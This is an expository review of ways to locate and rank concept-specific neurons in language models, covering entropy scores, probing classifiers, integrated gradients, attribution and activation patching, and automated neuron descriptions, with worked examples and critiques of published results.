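Scores based on entropy compare many labels at once. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, developed the best-known one, language activation probability entropy (LAPE). They ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia per language through models such as Llama-2 and recorded p_k, the share of tokens in language k on which a neuron's activation is above zero. They then rescaled these shares to add up to 1 and took the entropy:

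p′_k = p_k / Σ p_j

LAPE = −Σ p′_k log p′_k

With seven languages, a neuron that fires equally often in all of them scores log 7, or about 1.95. A neuron that fires only in French scores 0, and one that fires equally often in French and Spanish but in no other language scores 0.69. Tang and colleagues keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores.

The rescaling discards how often a neuron fires, so a neuron that fires on one French token in ten thousand, and never in another language, also scores 0. Tang and colleagues therefore require a neuron to fire often in at least one language (for Llama-2-70B, on more than 51.5% of tokens). *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar threshold to discard neurons that are almost always inactive. Such thresholds can also remove specialised neurons. D fires only on arithmetic, so its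 entropy is zero, but it fires on just 20% of arithmetic prompts and would fall below the threshold.

A low score doesn't guarantee that a neuron belongs to only one language. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that a neuron shared by several languages can still count as specific to each of them. In Llama-2-70B, about a quarter of the Chinese-specific and Japanese-specific neurons were the same.

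The results for English are harder to interpret. Tang and colleagues found 836 English neurons in Llama-2-70B, compared with roughly 5,000 to 6,200 for each of the other six languages. They suggest that English needs fewer specific neurons because it dominates the training data. But the score may also be missing English neurons. Because Llama-2 learned mostly from English, it may use some of the same neurons to process other languages. Those neurons would fire on every language and have high entropy, so the score would exclude them even if the model relied on them heavily for English.

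Entropy also depends on which labels the researcher includes. If the labels included French but not Spanish or Italian, a neuron for Romance languages would look specific to French.

Tang and colleagues tried replacing the firing rate with the average activation. Neurons chosen this way were less specific. For example, switching off the Indonesian neurons also made the model worse at Spanish.

### The weights of a classifier

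All the scores so far judge each neuron on its own. A researcher can instead train a classifier to predict the label from all the activations together, and rank the neurons by the size of their weights in it. The usual choice is logistic regression, which finds the weights θ that minimise

−Σ log P_θ(correct label | activations) + λ₁ Σ |θ_i| + λ₂ Σ θ_i²

The score of neuron i is |θ_i|. The last two terms penalise large weights, and the choice of penalty affects which neurons rank highly:

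- The L1 penalty (λ₁ alone, also called lasso) pushes most weights to exactly zero. If two neurons carry the same information, it tends to keep one and drop the other.
- The L2 penalty (λ₂ alone, or ridge) shrinks the weights without removing any, and spreads them over neurons that carry the same information.
- The elastic net uses both.

An L1 search could therefore miss some of Llama's six "an" neurons, which largely compensate for one another. A neuron's weight also depends on the scale of its activations, unless the researcher standardises them first.

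Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, used the elastic net to find units for grammatical properties in BERT and three other models. Their units are entries of layer outputs. To test the ranking, they kept 20% of the units and zeroed the rest in the classifier's input:

| Units kept in BERT | Accuracy, parts of speech | Accuracy, detailed syntax |
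|---|---|---|
| All | 96% | 92% |
| Top 20% | 90% | 75% |
| Random 20% | 28% | 71% |
| Bottom 20% | 17% | 59% |

The ranking is clearly informative for parts of speech. For detailed syntax, the top units did only slightly better than random ones, which Durrani and colleagues attribute to the network spreading that information across many units. Part of the gap between top and bottom units also comes from the choice of λ₁ and λ₂, which they set to make the gap large while keeping the classifier accurate.

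Sparse probing limits the classifier to k neurons. Gurnee and colleagues used it to look for over 100 features in seven Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. With k = 1, the method finds the neuron that best predicts the feature by itself. With larger k, it can find groups of neurons that don't stand out individually. In one early layer, three neurons each fired on "social security" and on many unrelated phrases, but the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other phrase tested.

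When a classifier needs several neurons to detect a category well, its accuracy doesn't show whether the model represents the category jointly across those neurons or just has a separate neuron for each simpler concept that makes it up. For example, a classifier that needs three neurons to detect living female soccer players may be using one for living people, one for women and one for soccer.

Finding the best k neurons exactly is very slow, so Gurnee and colleagues compared several shortcuts. These are the average F1 scores on new data:

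| How the neurons were chosen | One neuron | Eight neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.573 | 0.755 |
| Difference of means | 0.832 | 0.890 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.890 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.886 |
| L1 weights | 0.818 | 0.906 |
| Optimal search, limited to one minute | 0.831 | 0.902 |

The difference of means took about 0.3 seconds, and the optimal search took 53. Gurnee and colleagues first reduced each layer to the 1,024 neurons with the largest difference of means, or 50 for the optimal search. In the largest model, the cut to 1,024 removed 94% of each layer before the other rules were applied. The table therefore shows that the rules are about equally good at choosing from neurons preselected by difference of means, but not whether they would give similar results on a full layer. Rules with similar F1 scores may also choose different neurons.

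### How far the rules agree

*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) compared the lists that different methods produce. For each part of speech, it ranked the 768 entries of a layer's output in BERT by six methods and took the top 10, 30 and 50 from each ranking. A method's AvgOverlap is the average IoU between its list and those of the other methods. Two lists of equal size with an IoU of J share 2J / (1 + J) of their entries, so AvgOverlap also gives a rough idea of how many entries the lists have in common.

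| Method | AvgOverlap | Approximate share of units in common |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means (Probeless) | 0.269 | 42% |
| Elastic-net weights | 0.258 | 41% |
| L1 weights | 0.240 | 39% |
| L2 weights | 0.177 | 30% |
| IoU | 0.156 | 27% |
| Gaussian classifier | 0.086 | 16% |
| Random | 0.021 | 4% |

The Gaussian classifier models the activations for each label as a bell curve and adds units one at a time, always choosing the one that helps most.

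All six methods agree far more than chance would predict, so they are detecting a real property of the activations. But even the method with the highest agreement shares fewer than half of its units with a typical other method. Only the closest pairs share over 60% of their rankings, though Fan and colleagues report that figure in their abstract for the methods in general. The difference of means and the elastic net overlapped by up to 66%, the elastic net and L1 by up to 64%, and L2 and any other method by at most 29%.

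Fan and colleagues suggest treating agreement between methods as a sign that a method is right. This is risky because three of the six methods are the same classifier with different penalties, and their shared choices raise one another's scores. They acknowledge that a "lobby" of similar methods could distort the vote. Agreement also can't reveal a flaw in the inputs, because all six methods use the same inputs.

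Disagreement can be just as large on other tasks. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) compares L1 weights with AUC as ways to find neurons that distinguish AI-written text from human writing. The two lists barely overlapped. Zhou instead averaged each neuron's position across four rankings, and regards the disagreement between them as informative. In the invented example, such an average would rank C, which does at least fairly well on most rules, above D, even if D were the model's multiplication neuron.

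### Good classifiers and bad rankings

Researchers often judge a ranking by training a new classifier on the top neurons alone. If it predicts the label well, they conclude that the ranking found the right ones. Fan and colleagues show that this test is weak because random neurons can also score well. Classifiers trained on random BERT neurons identified parts of speech with an average accuracy of 0.81 using 30 neurons and 0.92 using 100. When neurons were ranked by difference of means, the top 30 scored 0.92 and the top 100 scored 0.96. An accuracy of 0.92 could therefore come from 30 well-chosen neurons or 100 random ones.

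Antverg and Belinkov examined the problem more systematically in multilingual BERT, again using the 768 entries of a layer's output. They ranked the entries by linear classifier weights, by the Gaussian method and by the difference of means, and added the reverse of each ranking and a random one. They tested all seven rankings with both a linear and a Gaussian classifier, for 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer.

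In almost half of the cases, the proper rankings beat the random one, which beat the reversed ones, as expected. In the other cases, one classifier did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than the other did with its own best ranking. Testing each ranking method only with its own classifier, as earlier work had done, would therefore have made a ranking look good because its classifier was good. When limited to a few neurons, the linear classifier even did better with the Gaussian method's choices than with its own. Control tasks, which train the classifier on meaningless labels, suggested that some of the Gaussian classifier's accuracy came from memorising words.

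Antverg and Belinkov also warn that a model may not use all the information a classifier can read from its activations. To test this, they shifted the top k units from their average for one label towards their average for another, such as from masculine to feminine, with larger shifts for higher-ranked units. A shift succeeded if the model predicted the same word with a different attribute, such as "made" instead of "makes".

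The difference of means, which usually trailed the other two in the classifier tests, came out ahead here. These are the shares of successful changes for Spanish in the second layer, at the point where shifting more units stopped helping:

| Ranking | Gender | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 37% (50 units) | 35% (60 units) |
| Linear classifier weights | 29% (50 units) | 28% (110 units) |
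| Gaussian classifier | 25% (80 units) | 19% (100 units) |

The test favors a ranking by difference of means, though, because it shifts each unit in proportion to that difference, so the top-ranked units are the ones it moves furthest. The test was also fairly imprecise. When 37% of Spanish words changed gender successfully, another 12% changed in some other way.

Zeroing the units hardly worked. Zeroing the same 50 units for Spanish gender produced errors on 1% of words, and none of those errors was the intended change. Researchers who want to know what the model uses can also score neurons directly by their effect on the output, with gradients or activation patching, instead of starting from their responses.

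### What the strongest activations leave out

Many searches look only at a neuron's strongest activations, either by ranking neurons by their maximum activation or by setting a very high firing threshold, but these activations can be unrepresentative. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron in a small Pythia model that fires on many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors" and "International Coven". In ten billion tokens of text, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who read only those 20 would have concluded that the neuron detects German words for beauty.

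Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's influence comes from its strongest inputs. They studied ResNet-50, an image classifier, where the units are channels that scan the whole image. They zeroed one unit at a time and recorded how much the model's accuracy and error changed on each image. Then they sorted the images by how strongly they activated the unit:

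| Images included, from the most activating down | Share of the unit's total impact |
|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

The strongest inputs matter more than average ones, especially in later layers, but over two-thirds of the impact comes from inputs outside the top tenth. One unit responded most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals. Searching only the strongest activations for "dog" would miss this unit. The figures may differ for language models, whose neurons are often inactive on most tokens.

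Haider and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2. A unit's activations for a given label usually formed a bell curve, and the curves for different labels were often centred at different values. In news articles sorted by topic, one unit was among the top 5% for every topic but had partly separate activation ranges for them, while another top unit had the same range for all topics. Haider and colleagues' method, NeuronLens, therefore assigns a concept to a range of activations instead of to the whole unit. To remove a concept, it zeroes the unit only when its activation falls within that range, which reduced damage to other concepts by up to 25 percentage points.

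Most scoring rules treat higher activation as more of the concept, so they do badly when a concept corresponds to a middle range of activation. For example, a neuron might always output 2 on arithmetic, and elsewhere output 0 half the time and 4 the other half. A researcher could tell from its activation exactly which prompts are arithmetic, yet its difference of means and standardised difference are both zero. Mutual information, which measures how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the label, would give it the highest possible score. In Gurnee and colleagues' comparison, however, the shortlist by difference of means would have excluded the neuron before mutual information was calculated.

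## Ranking neurons by their effect on the output

A neuron can be highly active on "6+8=" without helping the model answer "14". The vector it adds to the residual stream might raise every token's logit equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, or other neurons might cancel it out. Attribution scores therefore estimate how much each neuron changes a particular output, such as the probability of "14".

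The neurons with the largest activations can have much less effect on the output than those with the highest attribution scores. Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, tested Llama-7B on 3,141 factual sentences. For each sentence, they zeroed the ten MLP neurons with the largest activations, and the average probability of the correct answer rose from 21.5% to 22.9%. When they instead zeroed the ten neurons with the highest attribution scores, the probability fell to 9.2%.

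### Integrated gradients

Much of this work goes back to *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), in which Dai, Dong and colleagues looked for the neurons behind individual facts in BERT. They gave the model sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is __" and used integrated gradients, a method originally designed to measure how much each input to a network matters.

Let P(w) be the probability of "Dublin" when a neuron's activation is set to w. The gradient P′(w) is the rate at which this probability changes as w changes. If the neuron's actual activation is a, its score adds up the gradients on the way from zero to a:

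Attr = a ∫₀¹ P′(αa) dα

A computer approximates the integral with m equal steps (a Riemann sum):

Attr ≈ (a / m) Σ P′(ka / m), for k = 1 to m

Dai and colleagues used 20 steps. Here is an invented example with four, for a neuron whose activation is 4:

| Activation set to | Probability of the answer | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| 1 | 0.119 | 0.210 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.881 | 0.210 |
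| 4 | 0.982 | 0.035 |

The score is (4/4) × (0.210 + 0.500 + 0.210 + 0.035) = 0.955. The exact integral is P(4) − P(0) = 0.964, which is the probability lost by zeroing the neuron. Using only the gradient at the actual activation would give 4 × 0.035 = 0.14, which is far too low because the probability has almost levelled off at that point.

Computing gradients is faster than zeroing neurons. Zeroing requires a separate run of the model for each neuron, while a single backward pass (a calculation that works back from the output) gives the gradients for all of them. BERT has 36,864 neurons, and Dai and colleagues needed 13.3 seconds per fact, with nine prompts for each fact. That speed is possible only if the calculation scales many neurons down together, in which case each score is a share of their joint effect and may differ from the effect of zeroing that neuron alone. Arora and colleagues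 describe several other versions of the method for internal units. These versions scale the model's inputs instead and can give different scores.

After filtering the neurons over paraphrases of each fact, Dai and colleagues had about four left per fact. They compared these with neurons chosen in the same way but scored by raw activation:

| | Chosen by attribution | Chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|
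| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Neurons shared by two facts of different kinds | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Average activation on web texts likely to state the fact | 0.485 | 2.472 |
| Average activation on random texts | −0.018 | 2.244 |
| Change in the answer's probability when zeroed | −29% | −1.5% |
| Change in the answer's probability when doubled | +31% | −1.3% |

The neurons chosen by activation are active on everything, so they are a weak baseline. Beating them doesn't show that attribution would beat a score with a contrast set, such as the difference of means. The zeroing test also favours attribution, because the attribution score estimates the effect of zeroing. The web texts are a more independent check, since Dai and colleagues did not use them to choose the neurons.

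### Activation patching and its shortcut

Zero may be an unusual value for a neuron, and forcing a neuron to it can disturb the model in ways unrelated to the concept. Activation patching uses a value from another prompt instead. For "6+8=", it might work like this:

1. Run the model on "6+8=" and record how much higher it scores "14" than "13".
2. Run it on "6+7=" and record the neuron's activation.
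3. Run "6+8=" again, with the neuron's activation replaced by the one from "6+7=".
4. Take the drop in the model's preference for "14" as the neuron's effect.

Step 3 needs a separate run for every neuron. For Llama-3.1-8B's 458,752 neurons and 100 pairs of prompts, that is about 46 million runs, even when patching at only one token.

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating the result with gradients:

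effect of the patch ≈ (a′ − a) × ∂M/∂a

Here a is the neuron's activation on the original prompt, a′ is its activation on the other prompt, and M is the measured output, such as the preference for "14". Syed, Rager and Conmy point out in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that the calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair. The 100 pairs therefore need 300 passes, however many neurons the model has.

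The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with the activation. In the invented example above, zeroing the neuron from an activation of 4 lowers the probability by 0.96, but the estimate is 0.14. From an activation of 2, the true drop is 0.48 and the estimate is 1.0. The estimate can therefore miss important neurons and exaggerate the effect of others.

In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identify two common reasons why the shortcut misses components. An attention head may already attend almost entirely to one token, so its gradient is close to zero even though a large change would redirect its attention. A component may also have large positive and negative effects that cancel in the estimate. Kramár and colleagues propose corrections for both problems and recommend using the shortcut to pick candidates for real patching. To check for misses, they patch random groups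 of components that the shortcut ranked low.

### How few neurons are enough

Arora and colleagues use a variant called relevance patching (RelP), which multiplies the same difference in activations by a gradient from a simplified copy of the model. The copy replaces each nonlinear step with multiplication by a constant, set to the value used in the original model on that input. For example, the nonlinearity in Llama's MLP multiplies x by σ(x), and RelP treats σ(x) as fixed. RelP also fixes how much each attention head attends to each token, so a neuron's score excludes any effect it has by changing attention.

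Their main test is the subject–verb task mentioned earlier, with Llama 3.1 8B. They ranked the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences of each of four types and tested the ranking on 40 new pairs. Two measures describe how well a list of neurons accounts for the behaviour:

- **Faithfulness** is how much of the model's preference for the correct verb survives when every neuron outside the list is set to its average. A perfect list scores 1.
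- **Completeness** is how much of the preference survives when the neurons on the list are set to their averages instead. A perfect list scores 0.

About 200 neurons were nearly perfect on both. Integrated gradients needed more neurons to do as well, and it took ten backward passes instead of one. RelP also did better when Arora and colleagues ranked neurons without the paired sentences, using zero as the comparison. But on a separate benchmark for finding larger components, such as attention heads, it only matched ordinary attribution patching.

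A neuron search can therefore find a short list that controls a behaviour without first training a dictionary of features. But the list is this short only because the 200 neurons account for the choice between singular and plural, not everything the model needs to produce a verb. Setting the other neurons to their average preserves whatever they do on every sentence in the dataset, such as signalling that a verb comes next.

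In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) found an even smaller group in Pythia-1b. Eighteen neurons and one attention head accounted for most of the model's subject–verb agreement.

Yao and colleagues treat RelP's ranking only as a "hypothesis generator" and use interventions to decide where the list ends. To count neurons at the subject of the sentence, they look for the shortest list that passes two tests. Setting the neurons' activations to their averages must remove at least half of the model's preference for the correct verb. Replacing the activations with those from the sentence with the opposite subject must move the preference at least halfway to its value for that sentence. The 50% threshold is arbitrary, but it is based on the neurons' effect on the output, unlike a fixed cut-off such as the top 5%.

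Arora and colleagues also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Attribution selected 257 neurons. From these, the researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful written descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling the activations of five of the groups changed the model's top answer. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. These neurons clearly matter, but the researchers' own ideas shaped the final list, because they kept the neurons that made sense to them and left out the other 234.

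### Neurons that hold the answer and neurons that activate them

Yu and Ananiadou's score needs no gradients. It takes the residual stream x just before a neuron in some layer contributes, adds the neuron's contribution v (its activation times its output vector), and compares the log-probability of the answer token w with and without it:

score = log p(w | x + v) − log p(w | x)

They compute these probabilities by converting the vectors directly into token scores and skipping all the later layers, so one forward pass per sentence is enough to get every neuron's activations.

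They illustrate the principle with a vocabulary of four tokens, which score 1, 2, 3 and 4 before the neuron contributes. If the first token is the answer, its probability starts at 3%.

| The neuron adds | Probability of the answer | Neuron's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 3 | 0.6% | −1.6 |
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 20% | 1.8 |
| 6, 4, 4, 4 | 20% | 1.8 |
| 6, 2, 2, 2 | 64% | 3.0 |
| −6, −2, −2, −2 | 0.06% | −4.0 |

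The first neuron raises the answer's score but lowers its probability, because it raises a competitor's score more. The second and third have the same effect because only the differences between the tokens' scores affect the probabilities. The last is the same neuron as the fourth, but with a negative activation. These two would tie in a ranking by the size of the activation, although one promotes the answer and the other suppresses it.

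In the test with ten zeroed neurons, this score did better than seven simpler ones on both Llama-7B and GPT-2 large, though the runners-up were close. Zeroing neurons ranked by the increase in probability, without the logarithm, lowered Llama's average probability to 10.0%, compared with 9.2% for the full score. Yu and Ananiadou did not compare their method with gradients or activation patching.

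Because the score skips the later layers, it can find only neurons that promote the answer directly, which Yu and Ananiadou call "value neurons". Other neurons, usually in earlier layers, help by activating the value neurons. Yu and Ananiadou find these "query neurons" by taking the dot product of each earlier neuron's contribution with the value neuron's input weights. A large result means the earlier neuron pushes the residual stream in the direction that activates the value neuron.

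They apply the same idea to units inside attention heads, which they also call neurons. Zeroing the 1,000 MLP neurons that did most to activate the attention units behind an answer lowered the answer's probability by about 95% in both models, compared with about 1% for 1,000 random neurons.

Other searches can easily miss query neurons. Most value neurons promote tokens related to the answer. For example, one in GPT-2 large promotes "Chile", "Nicaragua", "Finland" and other countries. Few query neurons promote a recognisable set of tokens. One in the same model, for instance, promotes "Lion", "Bull" and "Liver". A search that requires matching output tokens, like Rai and Yao's, would discard most query neurons. The top-ranked query neurons also vary more from sentence to sentence. When the answer was a language, Llama-7B had 13 value neurons that ranked in the top 300 on more than half of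 the sentences, but only one such query neuron. Activation patching can find both kinds because it lets each change pass through the rest of the model.

### Replacing the examples with one vector

Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, apply a similar score to a whole concept instead of one sentence at a time. For hate speech, their method works as follows:

1. Run GPT-2 large on 2,000 hateful Wikipedia comments and average its last-layer state over all tokens and comments. The result is the "concept vector".
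2. Choose a list of hateful words by hand.
3. Feed the concept vector into the model as if it were the embedding of a single token.
4. Zero each neuron in turn and add up the absolute changes in the log-probabilities of the chosen words.

Zeroing each of n neurons separately on m examples would take n × m passes, whereas NEAT takes about n. For GPT-2 large's 184,320 neurons and 2,000 comments, that means 184,320 passes, plus 2,000 to make the vector, instead of roughly 369 million. Attribution patching would take only about 6,000 passes for 2,000 pairs, but NEAT's passes are shorter because each goes straight from the neuron's layer to the output.

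The shortcut feeds the first layer an average of last-layer states instead of the word embeddings it normally receives, so the neurons may behave unusually. Because the ranking uses absolute values, a neuron that suppresses hateful words can also rank as highly as one that promotes them.

Kavuri and colleagues tested NEAT's ten highest-scoring neurons on ten sentences from the hate-speech data. With those neurons zeroed, the model gave the correct last word an average probability of about 0.0005%, compared with 10% for neurons chosen by Yu and Ananiadou's score. The average log-probabilities were much closer, at −12.2 and −10.9. This would happen if the older method failed completely on one sentence and did about as well as NEAT on the other nine.

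It is also unclear whether the neurons have anything to do with hate. A model that guessed uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would score −10.8, so removing the ten neurons made the model worse than random guessing. Removing neurons that are essential for all text would produce the same result, and the test included no harmless sentences to rule this out.

The experiments on gender are more convincing because they compare two concepts. Kavuri and colleagues looked for "male-stereotypical" neurons by subtracting each neuron's effect on words such as "she" and "mother" from its effect on words such as "he" and "father". Zeroing the top 11 neurons lowered the model's accuracy at identifying men in short biographies from 98% to 5%, while its accuracy for women rose from 95% to 99%. The effect is specific to gender, but not necessarily to stereotypes. In a related experiment with clusters of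 neurons, they concluded that the neurons link gender to pronouns and don't merely store bias, which is unsurprising because the word lists used to find the neurons included "he" and "she".

Zeroing the same kind of neurons also reduced the model's preference for stereotypical sentences about Indian society from 61% to 50%. A score of 50% is expected from an unbiased model, but also from one that can no longer tell the two sentences apart.

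### Where the label enters

The researcher has to express the label "arithmetic" by choosing an output to explain and a state to compare it with, because none of these formulas includes the label itself. Both choices affect which neurons score highly.

Consider three invented neurons in a model that reads "6+8=", each of which raises the score of "14" by 1 for every unit of activation. One always has an activation of 2. Another has an activation of 3 on additions and 0 on subtractions. The third has an activation of 4 when the answer is 14 and 0 otherwise. These are their attribution scores for the output "14":

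| Neuron | Compared with zero | Compared with "6+7=" | Compared with "20−6=" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always active | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Active on additions | 3 | 0 | **3** |
| Active when the answer is 14 | **4** | **4** | 0 |

The search finds only the neuron for the answer when the other prompt is "6+7=", and only the neuron for addition when it is "20−6=". A researcher could present either result as the model's arithmetic neurons. In *How to think about activation patching*, Nanda describes a model as made up of many circuits, many of them active on any given input. Some have functions as general as detecting that the text is in English. The other prompt determines which of these circuits the comparison cancels out.

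A comparison with zero does not cancel the effects of neurons that are always active. When Arora and colleagues used this comparison for the Dallas question and similar tasks, 12 such neurons appeared in the results for every dataset, and the researchers removed them by hand.

The choice of output token can be just as misleading. In *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025) looked for neurons in Llama-2-7B related to school subjects such as biology and physics. To handle long answers, they turned the questions into multiple choice and scored each neuron by its contribution to the letter of the correct option. Some of the high-scoring neurons promoted "A" and "B", or common words such as "and".

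Chen and colleagues measured how much changing the selected neurons affected the model's output on the questions they came from, relative to unrelated questions. With Dai and colleagues' method, the ratio was 1.0, so the neurons were no more relevant to their own questions than to unrelated ones. After Chen and colleagues gave less weight to neurons that recurred across questions and removed the most common ones, the ratio rose to 4.4 for boosting the neurons and 5.6 for suppressing them.

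The ranking also depends on whether the effect is measured in probability or log-probability. When Yu and Ananiadou ranked neurons in Llama-7B by increase in probability, the top neurons were all in layers 23 to 31, but when they used log-probability, the range was 17 to 31. The answer's probability stays close to zero until late in the model, so earlier neurons barely change it, even when they have a clear effect on its logarithm. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) discusses the pitfalls of choosing what to measure, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2024) found little consensus on how to set up activation patching experiments.

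Attribution scores can at least show when a label doesn't fit. For addition problems, Arora and colleagues found neurons whose attribution depended strongly on the last digit of the answer, but none whose attribution depended on the answer's remainder when divided by 3.

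## Searching neurons through written descriptions

The searches so far all start by turning the label into inputs. If every neuron already has a written description, a researcher can skip that step and have a computer match the label against the descriptions. This needs no target set or contrast set, and trying another label takes seconds. The label also can't influence the descriptions, because a language model wrote them before the search. But the search now depends on the words that model used.

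### How a neuron gets its description

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They gave GPT-4 a few text excerpts that strongly activated a neuron in GPT-2 XL, along with the activation at each token, and asked for a short description. To score the description, they had GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activations on other excerpts, using a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

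They did this for all 307,200 neurons. Over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the "vast majority" scored poorly, according to OpenAI's announcement of the same title. Neuronpedia, now a large online platform for interpretability research, began as a game in which people described neurons, and half of their roughly 10,000 descriptions scored higher than GPT-4's.

In October 2024, the research organisation Transluce published descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, explain how they made them:

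1. Run the model on chat conversations and web pages, and collect the excerpts that activate each neuron most.
2. Give 10 to 20 of these excerpts, with the most activating tokens highlighted, to a version of GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned for the task, and have it write 25 candidate descriptions.
3. Have another fine-tuned model predict the neuron's activations from each candidate, on 20 new excerpts that activate the neuron strongly and 5 random ones.
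4. Keep the candidate with the best correlation.

The fourth step matters a great deal, because the candidates can disagree completely. These are five early candidates, slightly shortened, for neuron 8883 in layer 31:

| Candidate description | Score |
|---|---|
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" | 0.86 |
| Certain capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| Mentions of stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |
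| Technical or context-specific words | 0.04 |
| Terms from technical or official documents | 0.01 |

Had the pipeline kept the third candidate, a search for "stability" would have returned a neuron that detects the letters "ab".

Choi and colleagues describe each neuron's negative activations separately, so a neuron like the "John" one would get a description for the relevant side. The project cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

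The automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average for 100 random neurons, compared with 0.55 for a human expert's. The expert had also used the scores to improve the descriptions, but tried only about three per neuron. When a different model predicted the activations, the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34. The automatic descriptions still scored higher, but the scores depend on which model makes the predictions, so 0.61 is not directly comparable with the average of 0.151 that Bills and colleagues reported for GPT-2 XL.

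### From descriptions to a search tool

A simple keyword search for "arithmetic" would miss a neuron with the description "addition and subtraction". Search tools therefore convert the query and every description into embeddings, vectors that point in similar directions when two texts have similar meanings. If q is the embedding of the query and d_i is that of neuron i's description, a standard score is the cosine similarity:

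s_i = (q · d_i) / (|q| |d_i|)

This formula does not measure how the neuron responds to arithmetic, so two neurons with identical descriptions get identical scores, even if one fires on every sum and the other on only one in ten.

As of late 2026, Neuronpedia lets users search over 50 million learned features and other vectors, either by description or by entering a text to see which ones it activates most. The description search uses an OpenAI model to make embeddings of 256 numbers each, so a search for "cat" also returns descriptions that mention "feline", "tabby" or "animal". The site also hosts 8.6 million MLP neurons from ten models, with descriptions from the research community, according to Neuronpedia's *Introduction*.

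Transluce built its descriptions into an interface called Monitor. Users can look up neurons by meaning, group those with related descriptions, and edit a group to change the model's behaviour. Choi and colleagues report that the automatic grouping sometimes fails to produce informative groups. They also found "bible" neurons that were active on texts unrelated to the Bible. They suggest that several concepts may share these neurons, but the descriptions may also have been too narrow.

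For image models, the written description is optional. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) places each neuron in the embedding space of a model such as CLIP, which represents images and text together. A user can then search for the neurons closest to a text query. This avoids relying on a describing model's choice of words, but the results depend on which images and text CLIP places close together.

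### How well the descriptions fit

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the GPT-2 XL descriptions that had scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6%. For each description, they had GPT-3.5 list words that fit it, put each word in a sentence, and recorded whether the neuron fired. They then collected texts on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fit the description.

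On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the words that fit their descriptions, and 50% of the texts they fired on fit those descriptions. (The paper calls the first figure precision and the second recall, as Oikarinen and colleagues do.) For example, the neuron for "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia.

A description can score highly and still be wrong because the score uses so few excerpts. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The original scoring used five excerpts with strong activations, all of which would contain "2000", and five random ones. Only an excerpt with "2001" would expose the mistake. If a share n of all excerpts contain it, the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is

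1 − (1 − n)⁵ ≈ 5n

For a token that appears in one excerpt in a thousand, that is about 0.5%.

Oikarinen and colleagues measured this problem more generally. Correlation, which did best in their tests, is reliable only when the inputs are a random sample. When half of the inputs were chosen from those that most activated a neuron, making the label too broad lowered the score for only 60% of neurons, compared with nearly 100% under random sampling. Correlation's ability to tell right labels from wrong ones dropped from 0.88 to 0.66. Choi and colleagues' selection step is probably affected too, since 20 of its 25 excerpts are strongly activating. A neuron that responds only to percentages might therefore get the description "numbers and calculations" and turn up in a search for "arithmetic".

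One remedy is to test each description on inputs generated to match it. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) do this for image classifiers in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*. They group a neuron's 20 most activating images, match each group to phrases from a fixed list, and use an image generator to make pictures of each phrase. They then measure what share of these pictures activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of ordinary images. One neuron seemed to respond to both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat", but only 26% of the beard pictures activated it this strongly, compared with 98% of the coat pictures.

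In the classifier ResNet-50, an average of 86% of the generated pictures activated the neuron, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect, an earlier method. But Ji and colleagues discard descriptions that score below the average before calculating the final figure, which is bound to raise it. Without this verification step, the average was 73%. Part of the remaining improvement over CLIP-Dissect may come from leaving out neurons with no clear preference, and a search could then never find those neurons.

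Generated inputs also bias the result towards descriptions that are too narrow. If a neuron fires on all dogs, every picture of a poodle will activate it, so "poodle" passes the test as easily as "dog". Oikarinen and colleagues therefore advise against relying on such tests alone. Huang and colleagues' second check, which starts from texts that activate the neuron, would catch this mistake.

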